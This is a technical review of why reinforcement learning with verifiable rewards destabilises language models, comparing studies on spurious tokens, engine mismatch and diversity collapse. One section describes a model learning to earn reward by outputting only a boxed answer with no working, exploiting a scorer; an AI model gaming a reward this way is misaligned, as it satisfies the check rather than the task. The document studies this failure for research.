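A long solution has many incidental features, such as word choices, variable names and layout. Of 10,000 independent features like the one above, about 39 would match success exactly, and about 350 would match it in at least seven of the eight rollouts. Each feature that matches exactly gets a push of +4, the same as a step that made the answers right. Real features are not independent, so these counts are only illustrative.

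The chance that one feature matches success exactly in two separate groups of this kind is 1 in 65,536, so such coincidences rarely repeat. Training on a single problem removes part of this protection. Fresh rollouts still average out chance matches, but some habits, such as writing the memorised answer at once, really do go with success on that problem, and the policy never practises another problem on which they would fail.

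### What one update does to the tokens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested their hypothesis by making two updates from the same checkpoint and the same batch of rollouts. One was ordinary GRPO, and the other kept the advantages of the correct rollouts and set the rest to zero. They then measured the change in each token's probability across the batch and grouped the tokens by part of speech. The successes-only update mainly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens, while GRPO shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect reasoning steps.

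They also found that after a GRPO update, the probabilities of nearly half the tokens had moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantages would suggest. This mostly stopped when they left out the failed rollouts, so it must come from interactions between right and wrong answers.

According to their analysis, two tokens influence each other mainly if they are the same word and the policy was unsure of both. If the policy gave the word probabilities p and p′ in the two places, the influence is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − p′). This product is 0.0025 when both probabilities are 95%, and 0.49, nearly 200 times as much, when both are 30%.

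To check this, the researchers masked chosen tokens (left them out of an update) and measured the effect on another token's probability. Masking tokens that met both conditions lowered that probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for random tokens, the rate expected by chance. They also estimated each token's usefulness by sampling 256 continuations from just before it and 256 from just after it. Tokens that GRPO had strengthened were more useful on average than those it had weakened, in both right and wrong answers.

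The masking tests used plain gradient descent, while the training runs used the AdamW optimizer. AdamW rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the small remainder left after a cancellation does not always produce a small step. The successes-only result is also partly expected, because the researchers measured the changes on the same rollouts they had trained on, and reinforcing a set of solutions raises the probability of the formatting in them.

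It is less clear whether the formatting would spread to new rollouts. As with the shortcuts discussed earlier, training makes a habit more common on average only if answers with it are correct more often than the policy's other answers, whether or not the algorithm subtracts the group mean. A phrase that is equally common in right and wrong answers therefore does not become more likely on average, even when the policy is trained only on successes.

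YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive a more general result. If the policy solves a problem with probability q, an update that uses only the positive advantages moves the policy, on average, in the direction that raises q fastest, with a strength proportional to 1 − q. Ordinary training moves it in the same direction, so dropping the failures does not create an average preference for irrelevant phrases.

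Training only on successes can, however, let random changes accumulate on problems that the policy already solves. GRPO ignores a group in which every rollout is right, but an algorithm that gives each success a weight of 1 continues to train on it. Each update reinforces whichever wording was sampled, so the policy can drift towards a single wording even if no wording is better than another.

### Keeping right and wrong answers in the same update

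If cancellation keeps training stable, putting right and wrong answers to the same problem in different updates should make it less stable. Common training software does this by accident. Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 128 problems and then made four updates with 256 rollouts each. By default, their software divided the rollouts by token count, which scattered those for one problem across the updates. With a random division, an update would contain two of a problem's eight rollouts on average. If both were right, the update would reinforce the wording they shared with the wrong ones, without the wrong ones to cancel it. Those would be used in a later update, after the policy had changed.

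The researchers made two changes. The first kept all the rollouts for a problem in the same update. The second delayed each update until they could select a batch with enough correct and enough incorrect rollouts. For two of the three models, they set the minimum share of each at one half, so those batches had to be evenly split. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary batches | Rollouts kept together | Balanced batches | Both changes |
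|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

The ordinary run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed. Either change made training more stable, and the two together worked best. The researchers also tried the opposite, putting right and wrong rollouts into separate updates, and performance dropped substantially.

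This is good evidence that the composition of an update can determine whether a run collapses, since the first change affects neither the rewards nor the rollouts sampled at the start. It is weaker evidence for the spurious-feature explanation. The researchers do not identify a phrase or habit that spread in the collapsed run, and less noise in the updates could have stabilised training regardless of what the noise was reinforcing. Balancing the batches also discards some rollouts, which changes the mix of problems the policy trains on.

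### Whole runs on successes or failures only

Rejection sampling, which is older than GRPO, trains a model only on its successes. A developer has the model answer a set of problems, discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) introduced RAFT++, which adds clipping to this procedure, and compared it with GRPO. RAFT++ improved faster in the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed from about iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it.

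RAFT++ finished only slightly behind GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.5% under RAFT++ and to 53.9% under GRPO. RAFT++ plateaued but did not collapse. In a run with a Llama model, raising the upper clipping limit reduced the fall in entropy and improved the later stages of training. This fits the researchers' view that the slowdown came from a lack of exploration.

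Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that the loss of variety harmed performance in a way that pass@1 did not measure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems. With successes only, pass@1 on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 74.1%, but pass@256 fell from 96.9% to 91.2%. With failures only, pass@1 rose to 75.7% and pass@256 stayed at 96.9%. A model can improve from failures alone because penalizing a wrong token shifts its probability to the alternatives, with the most likely ones gaining most. This helps if the model already assigns high probability to good alternatives.

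In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models for 300 steps each, and training on failures alone worked less well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either successes or failures, though less than with both. The other two models needed both.

When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on successes only, its reward dropped sharply and then recovered, but the recovery was misleading because the model had learned to guess. Its outputs shrank until they gave a final answer with no working. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on most of the problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. When the same model trained on failures only, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress and it began to produce garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties on likely tokens keep moving probability to other tokens, including irrelevant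 ones.

YSS and colleagues report nearly the reverse for successes. In their tests with the three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B, training on positive advantages alone did as well as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. They based a method called WAPO on this finding and compared it with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO on mathematics and on questions that require several searches. They trained three models of three or four billion parameters for up to 600 steps. WAPO matched or outperformed the other methods, and its lead was clearest where they collapsed.

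| Study | Model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fast start, then a plateau just below GRPO | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Higher pass@1, lower pass@256 | About as good as GRPO |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | No improvement | About as good as GRPO |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improvement | Improvement |
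| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Bare answers, lower accuracy | Garbled text |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| YSS and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | About as good as DAPO | Fast start, then collapse |

Some of the disagreement about successes probably comes from differences between algorithms. When YSS and colleagues ran RAFT++ on SmolLM3-3B, the model's outputs late in training often shrank to terse answer templates. They blame the division by output length, which favours short successes. WAPO instead divides every rollout by a fixed maximum length. Unlike RAFT++, it also keeps the group average in the advantage, so a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time has little influence. Because the methods differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference prevents the terse answers.

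WAPO's stability is evidence against a strong version of the cancellation hypothesis, under which training without failures inevitably fills the outputs with templates. Failures seem to be one of several safeguards. Zhu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues got good results by training on both successful and failed rollouts but giving successes less weight. Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight to a tenth, and the best ratio Tang and colleagues tried was a half.

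The failures-only run with SmolLM3-3B is a bigger problem for the spurious-feature explanation. The model learned quickly and then collapsed even though the updates never directly reinforced a successful output, so features copied from rewarded answers could not have started the collapse.

To find the source of the damage, YSS and colleagues separately penalised tokens in failed rollouts that were likely in their context and those that were unlikely. Penalising only the likely tokens made the text increasingly random. Penalising only the unlikely ones often raised the reward at first, but the model later became overconfident and produced repetitive or generic text. Repetition before a collapse therefore does not prove that the scorer was rewarding repetition.

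### One problem, practised thousands of times

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the most direct experiment on a flawed reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with ordinary GRPO in thirty separate runs, each on a single problem. They chose ten problems that the model had solved in all of eight attempts, ten in some, and ten in none.

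Training on a single problem was usually harmless. In all twenty runs on problems that the model could already solve in at least some attempts, accuracy on MATH-500 ended above its starting value of 64.0%. Results on the ten hard problems varied much more. On three of them, the model never found a rewarded answer, and little changed. On the other seven, it eventually earned reward at least 98% of the time. Four of those seven runs raised accuracy on MATH-500, one to 71.4%, and three lowered it, one to 48.0%.

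On another benchmark, Minerva Math, the score rose from 16.2% to at least 21.7% in all 27 runs that earned reward, including the three that did worse on MATH-500. It stayed below 18.5% in the three runs that earned no reward. Because the improvement hardly depended on which problem the model practised, it probably came from something general, such as a clearer way of presenting answers. The same training can evidently improve a superficial habit while damaging reasoning.

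The researchers examined the harmful problems and found that the rewards often went to bad solutions. The answer to one geometry problem, which involves two parallel lines, an angle of 130° and a right angle, is 40. The model earned reward for an output that contained only the number 40 in an answer box. Another problem asks for the cost of taking pills for 14 days, which is $574, but the answer key wrongly gives the cost for one day, $41, so a model that finishes the calculation gets no reward.

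Training on the geometry problem alone had these effects:

| | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of outputs | 510.7 tokens | 45.7 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Most of the drop in output length came within 20 steps, before accuracy declined, so the researchers suggest monitoring length. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 83 problems out of 500, far more than chance would produce.

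The covariance formula shows why the failed rollouts gave no protection here. Suppose that two of eight rollouts give the bare answer and are right, while the other six contain reasoning and only one of those is right. Each right rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The bare-answer format therefore gets a net push of +2.58, and writing out the reasoning gets −2.58. These pushes don't cancel out within each format because omitting the reasoning correlates with success on this problem. The failures add to the damage because all of them contain reasoning, and their negative advantages make reasoning less likely.

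This experiment comes closest of those so far to isolating overfitting to a feature of rewarded outputs. A countable feature spread before accuracy fell, the scorer rewarded it, and the harm carried over to problems the model had not practised. The harmless runs on other single problems serve as controls, since they used the same model and algorithm. But the researchers did not repeat the run without rewarding bare answers, which would have tested the second prediction directly. Accuracy also showed no early gain, so the run reproduces only the collapse.

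Training on the single geometry problem is also an extreme case. With the paper's usual batch of 128 problems per step, the model would see that problem 7,424 times in 58 steps. In ordinary training on the 7,500 problems of MATH, it would see it about once in the same number of steps. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all the problems it had failed to solve in eight attempts, its average accuracy over five benchmarks fell only slightly, from 36.1% to 35.5%. Training on the full set raised it to 46.7%. Training on the hard problems together therefore didn't improve accuracy, but it also didn't cause anything like the fall caused by the single geometry problem.

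## Collapses traced to a small number of tokens

In the geometry run, the harmful feature was easy to see because it took up the whole output. Some researchers suspect that a few very unlikely tokens, perhaps one in 10,000, cause collapse, even though the answers containing them are otherwise sound and deserve their reward. If they are right, someone reading a sample of rewarded outputs could easily miss the cause. Other researchers also trace collapse to a few tokens, but they blame software that assigns the same token two different probabilities, or the penalties on wrong answers, rather than the reward.

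### Why an unlikely token gets a large gradient

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, make the most detailed case against rewarded tokens. They start from the push that one token gives the policy. At each position, the policy computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the sampled token had probability p, rewarding it raises its score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The length of this list of changes, the gradient at the scores, is

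$$\|g\| = |w|\,\sqrt{1 - 2p + \sum_v \pi_v^2}$$

where w is the rollout's advantage multiplied by the ratio used for clipping, and π_v is the probability of token v. The sum is close to 1 when the policy is confident and close to 0 when many tokens are about equally likely. With w = 1, the formula gives these lengths:

| Sampled token | The policy's other options | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
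| Probability 99.9% | One token at 0.1% | 0.0014 |
| Probability 50% | One token at 50% | 0.71 |
| Probability 0.1% | 999 tokens at 0.1% each | 1.00 |
| Probability 0.1% | One token at 99.9% | 1.41 |

When a policy is confident, its most likely token therefore produces almost no update, while a very unlikely token produces one about 1,000 times as large. If the unlikely token is a mistake in a response whose final answer is still correct, the update strongly reinforces the mistake. It also raises entropy, because it moves probability from the likely token to the unlikely one.

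However, the gradient's length can never exceed 1.41 times the weight, which is twice its length for a choice between two equally likely tokens. In Liu and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B, the suspect tokens had the largest average gradients, but these were only 16.7% larger than those of likely tokens at uncertain positions. If those likely tokens made up a fifth of the text and the suspect ones 0.01%, the suspect tokens would contribute about 0.06% as much total gradient length as the likely ones. Size alone can't explain how they would destabilise a run. They would matter more if their gradients had a common direction, for example if each of them slightly flattened the policy's distribution.

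### Which tokens count as spurious

Liu and colleagues define a spurious token as one that contributes almost nothing to a correct answer but gets a disproportionately large positive update. A training program can't measure contribution directly, so they use three conditions to identify these tokens. The rollout must have a positive advantage, the token's probability must be below 0.2%, and the policy's entropy at that position must be in the lowest 80% of the batch. The 80% threshold comes from the February 2026 version of the paper, and the revised settings lower it to 75%.

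Few tokens meet all three conditions. Their share peaked at about 0.03% early in training for the largest model and stayed below 0.01% for most of training in every model. Each training step used 256 problems with eight rollouts each. If the rollouts averaged 2,000 tokens, a step would contain about four million tokens, and a 0.01% share would be roughly 400 spurious tokens.

Some of the examples are clear mistakes. One solution correctly gives 6,901 as 67 × 103 but then adds "−1" to the product. The policy had given the minus sign a probability of 0.02% and ending the formula there a probability of over 99%. Other examples are formatting slips, such as a missing space after a plus sign. But several are just unusual wording. One answer divides sweets "between" 21 people, although the policy had given "between" a probability of 0.07% and "among" a much higher one. Another uses "calculation"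 where "code" was more likely. Neither choice makes the reasoning worse, so the three conditions detect unlikely tokens more reliably than errors.

### What masking them does to accuracy and entropy

STAPO masks these tokens out of the update and averages over the rest. Its natural control is JustRL, a published version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and equal weight for all tokens, because STAPO adds only the mask. Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each method. Entropy often exploded under JustRL, collapsed under ordinary GRPO, and stayed level under STAPO.

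The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks in the February version. "Full sampling" draws from all tokens in proportion to their probability. "Trimmed sampling" sharpens the distribution and draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

| Model | JustRL, full sampling | STAPO, full sampling | JustRL, trimmed sampling | STAPO, trimmed sampling |
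|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.2% | 38.2% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.7% | 58.8% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 55.7% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

The mask adds eight or nine points with full sampling but only 1.6 to 3.8 with trimmed sampling. Most of the damage under JustRL was therefore among tokens in the tail of the distribution, which the trimmed sampler never draws. The JustRL models could still reason nearly as well when they were prevented from choosing those tokens.

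A small increase in the chance of sampling very unlikely tokens could cause such a collapse. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being an unlikely choice that derails the answer, a 2,000-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one. If the chance per token rises to 0.1%, the chance for the whole answer rises to 86%. A policy can lose most of its accuracy this way even if its mathematical knowledge is intact and its most likely next token stays the same at almost every position.

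Two further experiments show that it matters which tokens are masked. Raising the probability cutoff from 0.2% to 20%, which masks far more tokens, reduced the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.4% to 7.2%. Masking every rare token in correct answers, regardless of entropy, did worse than masking nothing, and in the revised paper it made entropy collapse.

Besides removing noise, the mask biases training against rare tokens. Suppose a rare token makes no difference to the answer and appears equally often in right and wrong rollouts. Ordinarily its positive and negative updates cancel over time. STAPO masks the token only in right answers, which removes the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, so training steadily lowers the token's probability. This would keep entropy down even if rewarded slips had never caused it to rise. Masking the same tokens in wrong answers too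 would remove the bias and test more fairly whether those slips were the cause. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concentrates on correct answers and plan to extend it to incorrect ones.

The paper's claims have become somewhat more cautious. In the February abstract, Liu and colleagues say they "prove" that these tokens drive instability. In the May revision, they call the tokens a key factor in the abstract, although they still write in a later passage that the tokens cause it. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the theorem bounds the norm of a single token's gradient and does not establish whether a run will collapse.

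### A second group's results

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, accept the diagnosis but propose a gentler remedy, called TACO. It compares how surprising a token was with how surprising the policy expected its next token to be. With the default settings, it flags a token in a correct answer if

$$p < 0.01\,e^{-H}$$

where H is the entropy at that position. The cutoff is 1% when the policy is certain and 0.5% when it is choosing between two equally likely tokens. A flagged token keeps part of its positive weight, and the part shrinks as the token gets rarer. Where the policy is almost certain, a token with a probability of 0.1% keeps 19% of its weight, and no token keeps less than 10%.

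They also trained models with STAPO's mask. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests and two science tests, with three runs per method. The GRPO runs used the higher clipping limit.

| Model | GRPO | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6% | 29.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1% | 44.9% | 46.3% |

STAPO's advantage shrank to about one point. On the six mathematics tests alone, it gained 1.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 9.0 over JustRL in the original experiment. The runs were not equivalent, because Lou and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens while Liu and colleagues allowed about 15,000, and longer answers give spurious tokens more chances to do harm. Still, a gain that depends this heavily on the set-up only weakly supports the idea that spurious tokens are the main cause of instability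 in general.

Lou and colleagues included a control that the original experiment lacked, in which they reduced the weights of randomly chosen tokens in correct answers at the same rate and by the same amounts as TACO. With this change, the smallest model averaged 27.0%, compared with 31.7% for TACO in the same set of runs. TACO's benefit therefore depends on which tokens lose weight, not merely on weaker positive updates. Removing all the positive weight from the tokens TACO flagged gave 29.1%, which suggests that some rare tokens are worth learning.

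They then doubled the length of training for two models. GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and later declined, while its entropy fluctuated widely. With TACO, accuracy kept improving and entropy stayed steady. Of the results in both papers, this comes closest to preventing a rise and fall by withholding reward from particular tokens. But TACO also leaves all negative weights unchanged, so it applies the same one-sided pressure as STAPO, and the random control covers only the shorter runs.

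Lou and colleagues found local errors in rewarded rollouts. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark these errors in rollouts from the first 50 GRPO updates of the smallest model, and it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens per checkpoint. In one rollout from the four-billion-parameter model, the answer to a geometry problem began with a broken table, fragments of Korean and the word "Daisy", then restated the problem and reached the right result. The garbled tokens received the same advantage as the rest of the answer, 2.65, which is the maximum for a group of eight. However, Lou and colleagues describe the errors only as persisting, whereas the spurious-feature explanation predicts that they spread before performance falls.

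### Rare words that keep a policy exploring

Rare tokens can also be useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied "reasoning sparks", words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" that often start a new line of reasoning. A pretrained model uses them in many contexts, often with low probability. Under GRPO, the policy increasingly used them only where it already gave them high probability. "Wait" became a stylistic habit and stopped marking a real change of direction. Accuracy levelled off and then collapsed as entropy fell.

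On this account, penalties cause the harm. Useful rare words are much more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so training penalizes them more than it should. Once a word's probability is near zero, the policy hardly ever samples it, so training has little chance to reinforce it when it helps.

When Huang and colleagues added an entropy bonus to encourage randomness, the policy began to sample irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", and accuracy collapsed sooner than under plain GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model's best average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% without it.

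Their own method, Lp-Reg, protects a token only if it meets three conditions. The token must be among the least likely in the batch (the lowest 1% for a 14-billion-parameter model), it must have appeared in a rollout with a negative advantage, and its probability must be more than 2% of the most likely token's probability at the same position. The last condition filters out noise. For each protected token, the algorithm compares the policy with a copy of its distribution that has the noise removed, and adds a penalty if the policy's probabilities are falling toward zero for tokens that remain in the copy.

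With one update per batch of rollouts, Lp-Reg raised the best average score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 57.4% to 60.2%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably with it for 3,000 steps. Protecting rare tokens in both right and wrong answers also sustained training, but protecting them only in wrong answers made the model learn faster. When Huang and colleagues removed the noise filter, accuracy collapsed and entropy rose sharply.

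Lp-Reg and STAPO conflict less than they seem to. The February version of *STAPO* lists "Wait", "But" and "Since" among the most frequent spurious tokens, but the method masks a token only if its probability is below 0.2%. Lp-Reg's filter also classifies such a token as noise and leaves it unprotected wherever the likeliest token has a probability above 10%, which is nearly always true when the policy is confident. So "wait" can be a useful option when its probability is 5% but noise when it is 0.05%. The revised version of *STAPO* makes a similar distinction and lists "Wait" among the exploratory words that it keeps.

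The two methods also act on different answers. One withholds reward from very rare tokens in right answers, and the other, Lp-Reg, softens the penalty on moderately rare tokens in wrong ones. Both can therefore be good remedies, perhaps for different failures. The Lp-Reg tests show that changing only how GRPO treats wrong answers can stabilize a run that would otherwise collapse, which an explanation based on rewarded features alone would not predict. This agrees with YSS and colleagues' failures-only run, which collapsed without directly reinforcing any successful output.

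### When sampling and training software disagree

Another explanation is a mismatch between the two programs that most training systems run. An inference engine generates the rollouts as fast as possible, and a training engine computes the updates. Both start from the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently and sometimes at different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

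Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate this mismatch from the change in the policy during training. Let μ be a token's probability in the inference engine when the policy wrote it, π_old its probability in the training engine with the same parameters, and π its probability in the training engine now. The importance ratio of the token is

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} \times \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

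The factor π_old/μ measures the mismatch between the two programs. The factor π/π_old measures how stale the rollout has become through policy updates since it was generated, and it is the ratio that clipping limits.

The importance ratio corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution. If the inference engine draws a token 4% of the time but the training engine's policy would draw it 2% of the time, each appearance should count half. The exact correction for a complete answer is the product of all its tokens' ratios, but that product varies too widely to be usable, so algorithms weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng and colleagues show that this per-token weighting approximates the exact update only while the ratios stay close to 1.

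The approximation replaces a product with a sum. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.0. With 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real ratios fall both above and below 1, and their deviations largely cancel, so the error is usually smaller than in these examples. But the examples show why long answers are vulnerable, and why one token with an extreme ratio can matter more than thousands with small deviations.

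Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 30 billion parameters and 4,096 mathematics problems. They deliberately used lower precision for sampling than for training, which enlarges the mismatch between the two. With one update per batch, the run with the importance correction was the most stable. Removing the correction made training collapse rapidly and entropy drop sharply. Dividing by answer length, as standard GRPO does, lowered the final performance but didn't cause a collapse.

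This is strong evidence for the mismatch explanation, because the two runs had the same model, problems and answer check, and differed only in how much each sampled token counted. It is less clear how often mismatch causes collapses elsewhere, since many developers sample and train at the same precision, so their mismatch is presumably smaller.

The model in these experiments was a mixture of experts, which processes each token with a small selection of its parameters. A parameter update can change this selection, and so can a slight numerical difference, which then changes the probabilities much more. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested a remedy called Routing Replay, which records the selection made for each token and reuses it during the update. They tested one version that reuses the training engine's selection and another that reuses the inference engine's.

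With one update per batch, replay brought the training and inference engines closer together but didn't improve the results, and it couldn't prevent the run from failing without the importance correction. Replay became necessary when the researchers divided each batch among several updates, which makes the later ones stale. With two or four updates per batch, omitting either replay or clipping led to an early collapse. Reusing the training engine's selection worked better with two updates, but it could not keep training stable with four or eight, where reusing the inference engine's selection worked better. Both versions have the drawback of training the model with a selection of parameters that it might not make by itself.

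An earlier report, *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base on multi-turn tool use. In these runs, the gradients suddenly exploded after a period of stable learning. Some runs made only one update per batch, which ruled out stale rollouts as the cause in those runs, so the researchers investigated the mismatch between the training and inference engines. They have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

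### One bad token in an answer

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026), which describes a model that handles text, images and sound, reports that a severe mismatch between the inference and training engines on a few tokens, or even one, often made the whole answer break down. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine but only about 0.01 in the training engine. The other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001 on average.

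The inference engine would draw this token about 40 times as often as the training engine's policy would. The researchers regard such tokens as noise that the policy would otherwise rarely produce. Later tokens depend on it, so one bad draw can spoil the rest of the answer. If the answer still earns reward, the update makes the noise more likely. Entropy, gradient norm and the mismatch between the engines rose together in their runs on questions about images. The outputs became garbled, and the reward eventually fell.

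The LongCat team first tried importance corrections, which delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps. In the example, a correction would reduce the token's weight to about 0.025, but the later tokens would keep nearly their full weight, even though the policy generated them in a context that should rarely have occurred. Corrections based on an average over the whole answer can also fail, because one ratio of 40 in a 1,000-token answer shifts the geometric mean of the ratios by only 0.4%, and the algorithm treats the answer as normal.

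They solved this by discarding whole answers. One filter removes an answer if the two engines disagree by more than a set amount on any of its tokens. Another removes answers whose entropy is far above the batch average. With both filters, the reward rose steadily.

The direct comparison of probabilities is good evidence that mismatch introduced the noise. The success of the filters is weaker evidence, because the researchers used them together and the entropy filter would remove garbled answers whatever their cause. A supporter of the spurious-token account could argue that the filters worked by stopping the policy from being rewarded for nonsense.

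The two explanations may describe the same tokens in some runs. STAPO classifies tokens by their probabilities in the training engine, but a token with a probability of 0.1% there may have been much more likely in the inference engine. An importance correction would then reduce the token's weight, much as STAPO's mask removes it. Unlike the mask, however, the correction applies to both right and wrong answers. STAPO's cutoff of 0.2% would also have missed the LongCat token, which had a probability of about 1%.

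A run in which both engines compute identical probabilities could separate the two explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues mention that the developers of the inference engine vLLM have built such a system. If STAPO's mask still kept entropy steady in that run, mismatch could not be the reason the mask works. If ordinary training were already stable, the software probably produced the rare tokens in the original runs.

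### When correct answers become less likely

The remaining explanation applies to agents that answer questions by searching. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* attributes their collapses to lazy likelihood displacement, in which the likelihood of a rewarded correct answer stagnates or falls after an update instead of rising.

GRPO's advantage calculation can make parts of correct rollouts less likely. Suppose six of eight rollouts are right. Each right one gets an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. If a search query appears in two of the right rollouts and both of the wrong ones, its net weight is 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, or about −2.3. The query becomes less likely, even though two of the rollouts containing it earned a reward. Search agents are especially vulnerable because their right and wrong rollouts often begin with similar queries and differ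 only later.

A single displacement of this kind is harmless if other correct answers gain what these two lose, but the decline can reinforce itself. The table of gradient lengths shows that a token the policy was almost certain of produces almost no gradient, while one at 50% produces a substantial gradient. So when the policy loses confidence in its usual wording, all its updates become larger, including the penalties that are lowering the likelihood. The paper describes a slow decline in likelihood that speeds up and ends in exploding gradients and collapse.

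The paper's remedy is a penalty that applies only when an answer's likelihood falls, and only to the tokens responsible for the fall. Runs with this penalty stayed stable. The penalty is well targeted because it leaves the rewards unchanged and acts directly on likelihood, the suspected cause. But the falling likelihood could also be a symptom of noise from mismatched engines, which would lower the likelihood of correct answers too. In that case, the penalty would slow the damage without removing its source. To establish which comes first, a researcher would have to check whether likelihood starts to fall while the two engines still agree.

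### What the entropy curves can and cannot separate

Entropy is the quantity that these researchers plot most often, but it doesn't identify the cause.

| Run | Entropy | Accuracy or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, JustRL without the mask | Often explodes | Lower than with the mask |
| Huang and colleagues, ordinary GRPO | Falls | Plateau, then collapse |
| Huang and colleagues, Lp-Reg without its noise filter | Explodes | Collapse |
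| Zheng and colleagues, no correction for mismatch | Drops sharply | Rapid collapse |
| *LongCat-Next*, image questions without filters | Explodes | Reward declines |

Entropy can either drop sharply or explode when the engines are mismatched, so the direction of the change neither confirms a mismatch nor rules it out. Exploding entropy is equally consistent with rewarded noise, mismatched engines and badly chosen protection for rare tokens. Falling entropy is some evidence against STAPO's mechanism, because rewarding an unlikely token should raise entropy. It could instead reflect the loss of exploratory words, the concentration on a single strategy that Huang, Xu and Li describe, or the spread of a stock answer.

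The gradient norm is hardly more informative, because we would expect a sudden rise from any of rewarded accidents, noisy rollouts or falling likelihoods. In all three cases, the update contains more tokens to which the policy assigned low probability.

To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher can record each token's probability in both engines when the policy writes it, and recompute the likelihood of the same correct answers after the update. Separate runs from one checkpoint shortly before a collapse could then mask rare tokens in right answers only, mask them in right and wrong answers, correct for the mismatch between engines, or soften the penalties. The experiments described here each tested one or two of these changes, on different models and with different recipes, so several of the explanations may be correct, each for different runs.

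## Long runs with a correct answer key

A model can overfit in the ordinary sense even if every label is right, because practising the same problems often enough can teach it things that help only with those problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a twenty-epoch run in which single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off after the fifth epoch but did not fall, while success on the training problems kept rising.

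During the run, the share of training weight on problems that the policy solved in seven or eight of eight attempts also rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so it would ignore a problem solved in all eight attempts. This run apparently used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a running average, so it kept reinforcing those answers. (The paper names only "standard RLVR", but the run's final pass@256 matches the paper's REINFORCE results.) GRPO also reduced variety. On MATH-500, pass@256 fell from 96.2% before training to 93.0% under GRPO and 92.0% under REINFORCE.

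### How practice narrows the set of correct solutions

Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to a feedback loop. A correct solution that the policy already produces frequently appears in more rollouts, receives more reward, and becomes even more common at the expense of other correct solutions.

The simple model used earlier for shortcuts shows the effect. Suppose the policy solves a problem by method A in 40% of rollouts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Both methods always work, so the average success rate is 50%. The first update raises each method's score by its frequency times the difference between its success rate and the average, which is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for A but only 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B.

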